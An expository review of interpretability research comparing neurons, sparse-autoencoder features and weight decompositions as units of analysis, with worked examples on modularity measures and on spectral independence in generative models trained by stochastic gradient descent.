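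Cammarata warns against relying on the number, because it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. According to the essay, much of what looks like a mixture is a neuron whose original role has broadened. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron could easily call these unrelated.

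If SAE features are the true parts and neurons are mixtures of them, SAEs should find things that no neuron represents. According to the summary by Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*, the essay reports that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. The earlier results on FLUX and SDXL Turbo favor SAE features, which mostly did better than neurons. But Arora and colleagues got a hundredfold difference by changing the point of measurement, so neither comparison rules out neurons as the true parts of image generators.

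### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Most descriptions of neurons list what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output, a connection that is easy to miss when looking only at what activates it, because the two subjects seem unrelated.

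Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Another doubt was whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A third objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but the neurons involved generally represent related concepts.

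A neuron that adds "John" both when the text is about the password tool and when it is about the Gospel has a clear effect, but switching it off to remove the model's knowledge of the tool will also damage its knowledge of the Gospel. A clear label doesn't guarantee that one can change a neuron without disturbing anything else, which is what matters for editing.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a neuron's description predicts its behaviour. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs ("experts"). Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description is enough to tell a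 passage about Colorado from one about cookery. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. The simulated values undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

### The critics, and how many neurons a token needs

The essay attracted wide attention and some blunt criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects the responses from MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic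 picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron and still have no idea how the neurons together produce an answer. How much this matters depends on how many neurons contribute to the answer.

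Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the increase in loss within that same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of non-expert models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

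The original figure of 7.8 per cent also left out one expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the claim about single jobs. If predicting one token takes a quarter of a million neurons, labelling them is only a first step. Most will matter little for any particular question, and 200 were enough for verb agreement, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours are that simple.

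### Splitting the weights

Learned features miss part of what a network computes, so explanations built on them are incomplete, and better labels can't fix this. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) then available into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several SAEs, which can make the predictions even worse.

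Bushnaq was also among the researchers who proposed dividing up the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the full set of weights $\theta$ as a sum of components $P_1, P_2, \dots$, each the same size as the original, and look for components that are simple and rarely needed. For an input $x$, let $A(x)$ be the few components with the largest estimated effect on the output. Training minimises, up to weighting factors,

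$$\Big\|\theta - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 \;+\; D\Big(f(x;\theta),\, f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c\in A(x)} P_c\big)\Big) \;+\; \sum_{c\in A(x)} \sum_k \sigma_k(P_c)^p .$$

The first term makes the components add up to the original weights. The second term compares the output $f$ of the full network with its output when only the selected components are present. The third term penalises complicated components, using the singular values $\sigma_k$ of each component's weight matrices. These values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, so a component that acts along fewer directions receives a smaller penalty.

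The cat, car and tree layer shows why all three terms are necessary. Its weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix},$$

with one column for each object and one row for each neuron. There are at least three ways to split it:

| Split | Adds up to W? | Pieces needed for a picture of a car | Independent directions per piece |
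|---|---|---|---|
| No split, one piece | Yes | 1 of 1 | 2 |
| By row (neurons) | Yes | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| By column (objects) | Yes | 1 of 3 | 1 |

The undivided matrix would do as well as the columns without the last term, since it also needs only one piece, and the rows would do as well without the middle term. Only the split by object does well on all three terms. The method does not specify cats or cars, or that there should be three pieces.

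Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks for which they knew the right answer. In a network that stores five features in two dimensions, the method found one component per feature. In a network that appears to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, it found components that mostly matched single functions. This second result is now harder to interpret. Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found that the network performed well because its training target unintentionally mixed the inputs, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing.

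The original method was expensive, because every component is as large as the whole network, and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced it with *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They split each weight matrix into pieces with a single direction each, and train a small network to estimate how important each piece is for the current input, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by a random number between its importance and 1:

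$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1},$$

and penalise any change in the output. If a piece has importance 0, it should be possible to remove all of it, half of it or none of it, in any combination with other unimportant pieces, without consequences. A piece with importance 1 always stays. Another penalty pushes the importances towards zero, so that a piece counts as important only when the output depends on it. This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once, when two errors might happen to cancel.

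Christensen and Riggs then applied this to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy transformer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, they located pieces connected with concepts such as golf and basketball. GPT-2 small is the largest network in these studies, but finding a few recognisable pieces falls far short of decomposing it. Goodfire's audits of neurons, by comparison, extended to models with trillions of parameters.

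Weight components would have one clear advantage over SAE features if the method worked at scale. They add up to the original weights, so the description leaves out no part of the network. But the result still depends on the strength of the penalties and on the inputs used in training. A component that is never needed on ordinary text will get an importance near zero, even if the network relies on it for some rare request.

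### Experiments that could settle it

The neuron view and the superposition view predict different things about narrow layers, and Cammarata's retraining experiments begin to test those predictions. Their weakness is that they depend on a judgement of which things are related. Raters who don't know the hypothesis could judge whether things that share a neuron are more alike than random pairs, before anyone proposes a common theme such as a V shape. The result would then be much harder to dismiss.

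Researchers should test weak activations separately. In the toy layer, neuron 1 has a value of 1 for a cat and −0.5 for a car. Setting the −0.5 to zero lowers the estimate for the car from 1 to 0.75, so the next layer was using it. If deleting weak activations in a large model mainly harms rare or difficult predictions, average loss could rise only slightly even with a good deal of superposition. Researchers should apply Bushnaq's comparison with training compute to neurons as well as SAEs. Otherwise they will compare a 2.9 per cent rise in loss for neurons with a large loss of compute for SAEs.

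The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that a main reason for this research was to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. The methods should therefore be compared on unusual inputs, such as the scrambled request for malware on which transcoder graphs consisted almost entirely of error nodes. Neurons have no such error nodes. If the neurons active on the scrambled words had recognisable functions, and changing them stopped the model from refusing, that would be a strong argument for neurons. A long list of neurons with no apparent connection to malware would favour learned features or weight components, if either did better on the same prompt.

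The best unit may also depend on the purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to popularise learned features, no longer makes a full decomposition its main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Someone investigating misbehaviour can use whichever unit reveals the cause, but someone who wants to replace one part of a model without changing the rest needs units that can be separated as well as understood.

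## How modular are trained networks when modularity is measured?

There are three main ways to measure how cleanly the chosen units separate. Researchers can look for groups of neurons with strong connections to each other, search for a subset of the weights that can do a task alone, or remove parts and see which abilities suffer. These measures can disagree because strongly connected neurons may not do the same job.

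### Clustering the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a connection. An algorithm divides the neurons into $k$ clusters $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and tries to make the normalised cut small:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

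$W(X_i,\overline{X_i})$ is the total strength of the connections that leave a cluster, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strengths of all the connections at each of its neurons. The n-cut divided by $k$ is roughly the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it.

A network with a few very large weights will show some clustering by accident, so Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with versions whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. One test used small digit classifiers, trained with dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) and then pruned to a tenth of their weights. With ten clusters, about 67 per cent of the connection strength led outside a cluster, against 74 per cent after shuffling. All ten trained networks were more clustered than every one of their 320 shuffled versions. The difference is reliable, but the clusters are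 hardly independent, because two thirds of the connection strength crosses their boundaries.

Large image classifiers trained on ImageNet were also reliably more clustered than their shuffled versions. A mid-sized classifier usually wasn't, unless training included both dropout and pruning. A network trained to add two digits shown side by side became more clustered, relative to its shuffled versions, when the digits in each training picture were unrelated than when they were the same. This would be expected if separate groups of neurons processed the two halves of the picture.

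*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies the same approach to a language model. It links the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 by the channels through which they communicate, and finds five communities. The modularity score of this division, the share of link weight inside communities minus the share expected by chance, is 0.283. This score is hard to interpret alone, because an algorithm that searches for the best division will find a positive score even in a random graph.

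None of this shows what a cluster does. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) switched off clusters in image classifiers, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with that from switching off random groups of the same size. An unusually large number of clusters were important for accuracy, although the typical cluster often mattered no more than a random group. The neurons in a cluster also tended to respond to the same synthetic image. But removing a cluster almost never hurt some classes of image much more than others, so the clusters generally did not specialize in particular classes, such as dogs or ships.

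### Masks that isolate a subnetwork

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that neurons are the wrong thing to cluster. Two computations can pass through the same neuron and use different weights, in which case the neuron is little more than a shared wire. They start from a task instead. They freeze a trained network and learn a mask $b_i$ for every weight,

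$$w_i' = b_i\,w_i, \qquad b_i \in \{0,1\},$$

with a penalty that removes any weight the task doesn't need. The mask can only keep or delete a weight, because rescaling weights could change the function that the network computes.

In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$. Csordás and colleagues learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for $a+b$, then inverted it to delete exactly those weights.

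| Weights kept in a feedforward network | First sum correct | Second sum correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Mask for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except that mask | 20% | 94% |

The two sums are nearly separate in the network even though they are the same operation, so the network has learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues repeatedly found that networks give different functions different weights but don't reuse one set of weights for a function they need in two places. *Position* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) cites this work as evidence that networks decompose into reusable subcircuits, but Csordás and colleagues found the opposite about reuse. The difference matters for model editing because correcting an error in one copy of a function would leave the other copy wrong.

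Csordás and colleagues also used masks to find structure that clustering had missed. In image classifiers, they identified weights that served a single class. When they deleted the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed.

The method's weakness is that someone has to specify the task first. Learning a mask of which weights to keep is also a kind of training, so the resulting subnetwork could do the task in a way the full network doesn't. Inverting the mask gives better evidence because it shows that the full network performs worse without those weights. This test works only when the two sets of weights don't overlap.

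### Double dissociation

Suppose removing part A of a network ruins task A and spares task B. This could mean that part A serves task A, or that task A is more fragile and any damage would ruin it. To rule out the second explanation, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which removing part B also ruins task B and spares task A.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a number. Let $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ be the fall in accuracy on the task that a removal is meant to hurt, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ the fall on the other task. The double dissociation index is

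$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\Big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}}) - \max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\; 0\Big).$$

The measure subtracts the larger of the two side effects from the smaller of the two intended effects. One experiment used ten small recurrent networks, each of which updates a list of 256 numbers at every time step. Each network received noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, and a cue indicated which one to report.

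| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion part | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour part | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Everything else | 0.724 | 0.720 |

Removing the motion part lowers accuracy by 0.364 on motion and 0.036 on colour. Removing the colour part lowers it by 0.314 on colour and 0.026 on motion. The index is therefore $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$.

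The score of 0.278 is about three quarters of the maximum possible on this task. Each question has two possible answers, so a network that guesses is right half the time, and accuracy can fall by only about 0.37. Index values from tasks with different guessing rates are therefore not directly comparable. Such scores can also have other flaws. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which removed parts of language models to compare the damage to reading and to writing, withdrew two of its indices because one had no fixed scale and a term that both scores shared explained the other.

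The last row of the table shows that the split is incomplete. Removing what belongs to neither part lowers performance on both tasks by about 0.15, so the tasks share some of the network.

### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

The motion and colour parts in that table are not groups of neurons. Saha and colleagues multiply the activations $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks,

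$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{res}}\,],$$

one for each task and one for the remainder. To remove a part, they set its block to zero and multiply by $Q^{-1}$ to get back to ordinary activations. They allow three kinds of matrix, each more permissive than the last:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each part is a set of whole neurons.
- An orthogonal matrix rotates the space of activations, so each part is a set of directions at right angles to those of the other part.
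- An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the space. A limit on how unevenly it may stretch keeps it from becoming extreme.

Two neurons are enough to show the difference between reordering, rotation and a general linear map. If one neuron computes $a+b$ and the other $a-b$, each depends on both quantities, so reordering the neurons doesn't separate $a$ from $b$, but a rotation does. If the neurons compute $a$ and $a+b$, the directions for $a$ and $b$ are (1, 1) and (0, 1). These are not perpendicular, so no rotation can separate the two quantities, but a linear map can do so by subtracting the first neuron from the second to get $b$.

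Saha and colleagues applied the tests to recurrent networks that had each learned 11 simple tasks. Earlier researchers had found specialised groups of neurons in such networks when the neurons used the softplus function, whose output is never negative, but not when they used tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1. The comparison used two tasks with nothing in common: pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger.

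In the tanh networks, the index was 0.00 when the researchers assigned single neurons to tasks by how selective they were, and 0.08 when they searched for a better assignment. It rose to 0.37 with a rotation and 0.47 with a linear map. Someone who tested only neurons would have concluded that these networks were entirely entangled. In the softplus networks, the index was 0.59 for single neurons, 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map should give an index at least as high as the best rotation. The small drop presumably means that the search missed the best map.

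A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network doesn't have. Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion and colour networks. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, against 0.261 for the real ones. Related tasks also stayed inseparable, even with the most favourable settings:

| Pair of tasks | Softplus, best linear map | Tanh, best linear map |
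|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| One is the other plus a memory delay | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Same comparison, one with a cue about what to attend to | 0.05 | 0.00 |

These failures make the successes more credible. They also limit the claim in the paper's title, because the tasks were separable in only one of the three kinds of pair. Tasks that share a computation should overlap, and for them the network is hardly modular, even if it is "more modular than single neurons suggest".

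### Syntax and meaning in GPT-2 XL

Saha and colleagues tried to separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning in language models. They trained the maps on 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same structure but a different topic. For example, "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as a sentence about birds communicating through songs in their throats when nesting.

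They tested the result on 627 other sentences by looking for each one's nearest neighbour. If the split works, the grammar part should find sentences with the same structure and the meaning part should find paraphrases. The score is the advantage of the right part over the wrong one, as a share of the right part's success. These are the scores for GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters:

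| Matrix allowed | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation (whole neurons) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

With a linear map, the meaning part found the grammatical match only about 5 per cent as often as the grammar part did. Sets of whole neurons did not separate meaning from grammar.

Results were similar for the content and style of images in vision models. In the image classifier Swin-Base, a linear map split the representation into a style part and a content part. An image's nearest neighbours in the style part shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content part. When the parts were made of whole neurons, the ratio was 1.1. ResNet classifiers were an exception and hardly separated style at all.

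The paper's abstract describes both results as dissociations under ablation, but these experiments removed nothing. They show that one can extract grammar and meaning separately from GPT-2 XL's activations, not that the model would lose its grammar and keep its meaning if the grammar part were removed. The paper's motion and colour networks give reason for caution, because a single direction predicted the strength of the motion well ($R^2 = 0.77$), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the natural next step.

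### Readable but not removable

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, removed parts of three open language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and asked whether each had neurons dedicated to a particular domain. They used two sets of four domains. The first was school subjects, all in English: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

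For each neuron, they measured what share of its average activity came from each domain. A neuron with no preference gets 25 per cent from each of the four domains. They then switched off the 2 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference for one domain, and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of random neurons.

A simple classifier could identify a question's subject from the activations with more than 85 per cent accuracy, but none of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60 per cent for any subject. Removing a subject's neurons hurt performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat, which slightly overstates it given the ratio of 2.4, but the neurons are far from cleanly separated by subject.

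For languages and code, 0.65 to 1.14 per cent of neurons passed the 60 per cent threshold, and removing a domain's neurons did at least 37 times as much damage to that domain as to the others. In the largest model, removing the Chinese neurons raised the average prediction error on Chinese text by 8.58 nats more than a random removal did, which means the probability of the correct next token fell by a further factor of about 5,000. The error on English text rose by 0.013 nats.

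Armstrong and colleagues also gave the models 150 math word problems in English. Removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did, while removing the English neurons had a large effect in only one model. Deleting the "code module" to stop a model from writing programs would therefore also make it worse at math word problems.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the granularity of the training data. Chinese text and program code use largely different tokens from English, so training on them repeatedly adjusts a different set of neurons. Biology and history questions share most of their words and grammar, so they adjust the same neurons. The paper concludes that dedicated neurons form "where and only where" the training data was divided at the level of tokens. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by training a model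 on differently divided data, and the paper only presumes how much Chinese mathematics each model was trained on.

The "only where" part is hard to reconcile with results from much larger models. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Most of these tasks are in ordinary English. For each task they found the 0.1 per cent of neurons that mattered most for the answer, and replaced those neurons' activations while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they didn't. The ratio was highest for language, where replacing the activations for one task did about 44 times as much damage within the domain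 as outside it. For physical and social reasoning, the ratio was only about four.

Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies chose neurons. Armstrong and colleagues chose them by how active they were, while Han and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the answer. A neuron could be equally active on biology and history questions but affect the answers to only one of the two. Model size and ability may also matter. In GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other.

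Both studies began with domains that people had defined. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons without specifying any behaviour in advance. It found thousands of groups, for behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. Groups of at most 128 neurons were necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, within at least one layer, on 10.3 per cent of new prompts. Behaviour on the other prompts may depend on larger groups, or on parts of the model that aren't made of neurons.

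### What this means for generators

Language models provide the best evidence here that a generator can have separable parts. The evidence supports broad divisions, such as those between Chinese and English or between grammar and reasoning, but it gets weaker as the functions become more alike. This is a problem for editing, because people usually want to change one thing while leaving similar things unchanged.

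A double dissociation also doesn't show that two parts are modules in the strict sense, which requires that every state of one part be able to occur with every state of the other. Two parts could each serve a single task and still have states so closely matched that swapping one part's state between runs would produce a combination that never normally occurs in the network.

Saha and colleagues studied recurrent networks and vision models, and the clustering and mask experiments used classifiers. None of these are generators. The face clusters found by swapping activations are still the most direct evidence of modularity in image generators. None of the studies above reports a double dissociation index for an image generator.

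The closest evidence comes from research on removing concepts from text-to-image models, and it is mixed. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) switched off 23 neurons for Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The style disappeared, but pictures of unrelated things, such as a realistic man, also got worse. Switching off 14 neurons for dogs did not stop the model from drawing dogs. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compared the neurons that respond to 40 concepts in version 1.4. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, up to 71 per cent of the neurons that responded to either concept responded to both.

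*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing a concept mainly affects concepts with related meanings. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) measured how far a concept's activations overlap with those of its neighbours. The overlap was 0.77 to 0.89 for kinds of animal but only 0.27 for castles. If this holds generally, a castle may be fairly easy to separate from other buildings, while a spaniel may be very hard to separate from other dogs.

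A proper test would remove two groups of channels in turn, one for each of two concepts, and measure how each removal affects both concepts. Bau and colleagues did half of this when they removed the tree units from a generator of church scenes and found that the trees shrank and the buildings stayed. Nobody has reported removing the building units and checking that the trees stay. A segmentation network could measure the effects by counting tree and building pixels. Church scenes may be a poor choice for this test, though, because nearly every training picture contains a building, which may make buildings hard to remove.

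## Does ordinary training keep mechanisms independent, and does enforcing independence help?

Some trained networks have parts that separate fairly cleanly, but no measurements have shown whether training encourages this separation. In *A Theory of Independent Mechanisms for Extrapolation in Generative Models*, Besserve and colleagues argue that the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, can work against independence. They derive the effect in very simple linear generators, then look for signs of it in a VAE trained on faces. Research on diffusion models has since tested the related idea that a generator handles new combinations better if it generates each part of an image using only local information.

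### Many ways to divide the same work

In the toy eye generator described earlier, the first layer places the two eyes and the second draws them. Both layers are convolutions, and the input $Z$ is a blank image with one bright pixel at a random position, so the picture is

$$X = k_2 * k_1 * Z,$$

where $k_1$ contains the spacing and $k_2$ the shape of the eye.

The pictures determine only the combination of the two layers. A Fourier transform describes each layer by its strength at every spatial frequency, from broad shapes to fine detail, and turns convolution into multiplication. Doubling one layer's strength at some frequency and halving the other's therefore leaves the pictures unchanged. Every pair of layers that differs from the true pair only by compensating changes like this one is also a perfect solution. Besserve and colleagues prove that there are no others if the layers are invertible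 and the data determine their combined effect.

Besserve and colleagues define extrapolation as applying a transformation $g$ to the first layer and keeping the second unchanged. Each $g$ gives a new distribution. For the eye generator they use horizontal stretches, which can fill the picture with interference patterns if the computation is divided wrongly between the layers. The researcher has to choose the family of transformations, and the right choice might depend on the application.

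### The generic ratio

Nobody knows the true layers behind real photographs, so Besserve and colleagues turn the random-transformation test described earlier into a number. They divide a property $\varphi$ of the output by its average over random stretches of the first layer:

$$\rho = \frac{\varphi(f_1, f_2)}{\mathbb{E}_g\,\varphi(g\cdot f_1, f_2)}.$$

Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the model's two layers and $g$ is a stretch. This is the generic ratio, and it should be 1. If $\varphi$ is the total power of the picture, leaving out its constant background, the ratio becomes

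$$\rho = \frac{\langle |\hat k_1|^2\,|\hat k_2|^2\rangle}{\langle |\hat k_1|^2\rangle\,\langle |\hat k_2|^2\rangle},$$

where $\hat k$ is a layer's strength at each frequency and the angle brackets average over frequencies. The ratio exceeds 1 when both layers tend to be strong at the same frequencies. A ratio of 1 means that their squared strengths are uncorrelated, which Besserve and colleagues call spectral independence. The true eye generator has a ratio of exactly 1 as long as the eyes are far enough apart.

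A version with four frequencies is small enough to work out by hand. The true first layer has strengths $b = (1,2,1,2)$ and the true second layer has strengths $a = (1,1,2,2)$, so the output has strengths $(1,2,2,4)$. Two equal layers with strengths $(1,\sqrt2,\sqrt2,2)$ give the same output. In this model, a stretch by $g$ rearranges the first layer so that position $k$ takes the value from position $gk$ (mod 5).

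| Stretch $g$ | True first layer after the stretch | Power with the true layers | Power with equal layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | (1, 2, 1, 2) | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 2, 2) | 8.50 | 5.00 |
| 4 | (2, 1, 2, 1) | 6.25 | 4.00 |
| Average | | 6.25 | 5.06 |

The true layers have a ratio of 6.25/6.25 = 1, and the equal layers have a ratio of 6.25/5.06, or about 1.23. The two models fit the data equally well, but after a stretch by 3, the true model outputs (1, 1, 4, 4) and the equal-layer model outputs about (1.4, 1.4, 2.8, 2.8).

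The test can reject some bad solutions, but a ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee the right division. The layers $a = (1,1,1,1)$ and $b = (1,2,2,4)$ also fit the data and have a ratio of 1, although the second layer does nothing. An eye generator would also pass the test if its first layer passed on the single pixel unchanged and its second layer drew both eyes at once, but stretching its first layer would never move the eyes apart.

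### How gradient descent makes the layers equal

At a single frequency, the layers have strengths $a$ and $b$ and the data have strength $c$. Training minimises $(c-ab)^2$, which is zero for every pair with $ab = c$. If $c = 1$, both (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) give zero loss. Gradient descent on the exact loss, with very small steps, never changes $a^2 - b^2$, so the starting point determines which pair it reaches.

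Stochastic gradient descent uses noisy examples instead of the exact loss. Suppose that step $n$ uses the example $c_n$ and that the error is $e_n = c_n - a_nb_n$. With learning rate $\lambda$, the updates are

$$a_{n+1} = a_n + 2\lambda b_n e_n, \qquad b_{n+1} = b_n + 2\lambda a_n e_n.$$

Let $D_n$ be the gap between the squares of $a_n$ and $b_n$. Squaring both updates and subtracting gives

$$D_{n+1} = (1 - 4\lambda^2 e_n^2)\,D_n.$$

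Noise in the examples keeps the errors from vanishing even after the model fits the data, so the gap between $a^2$ and $b^2$ keeps shrinking slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and errors of about 1, each step removes only 0.04 per cent of the gap, but 10,000 steps reduce it to about 2 per cent of its original size.

With several frequencies, the same thing happens at each one, and training ends near the equal layers in the table. Equal layers give the highest possible ratio, which is the worst result by the measure above, because the output fixes the numerator and equal layers minimize the denominator. Besserve and colleagues prove that if the true strengths are random and vary, the ratio stays above 1 as the number of frequencies grows. In simulations of the eye generator, the two convolution layers also drifted towards equal strength at each frequency.

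But the result depends on the algorithm. When Besserve and colleagues updated $a$ before computing the gradient for $b$, the model drifted towards a large $a$ and a tiny $b$ instead of equal values.

### Does the same drift occur in deep networks?

Part of this result holds for any model in which one group of weights can be multiplied by a positive number and another group divided by it without changing the loss. The weights into and out of a ReLU neuron have this property, and some of the weights in attention layers often do too. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) prove in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that gradient noise pushes two such groups towards a particular balance. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pushes in the same direction. When they trained a small ReLU network, the gradient noise in its two layers balanced, and the sizes of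 the weights balanced approximately. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) also predicts that gradient noise will balance between the layers of a deep network by the end of training.

However, this general result concerns the overall strength of a neuron's weights, which doesn't affect the generic ratio. Doubling every entry of $a$ multiplies the top and bottom of the ratio by four. The toy model loses spectral independence because its layers are linear, so training can rebalance them separately at each frequency. A nonlinear function between the layers usually prevents this. For example, a ReLU network can compensate for a change in one channel's overall strength, but generally not for a change at only one of that channel's frequencies. The drift is therefore well supported, but the claim that deep networks lose spectral independence needs separate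 evidence.

### Enforcing independence in the toy model

Besserve and colleagues propose to counteract the drift by alternating ordinary training steps with steps that push the generic ratio towards 1. The extra step minimises

$$\left\langle |\hat k_2|^2\left(\frac{|\hat k_1|^2}{\langle|\hat k_1|^2\rangle} - 1\right)\right\rangle^2$$

by adjusting the second layer. If the ratio is too high, the step weakens the second layer at frequencies where the first is stronger than average and strengthens it where the first is weaker.

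Besserve and colleagues ran 200 simulations of the convolution model, starting near the true solution. Without the extra step, the ratio rose well above 1. The extra step prevented this and brought the layers closer to the true ones. But after a very large number of iterations, the solutions got worse again even with the extra step. This is unsurprising, since fixing one average still leaves many ways to split the computation between the layers. They suggest using the step for a limited time or adding further constraints.

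### Hair colour and stretched faces

The fluorescent-hair edit needed no special training. Besserve and colleagues flipped the sign of the weights from the hair channels to the output colours, which made the hair pink. When they also exchanged the red, green and blue outputs of those channels, the hair became green or blue.

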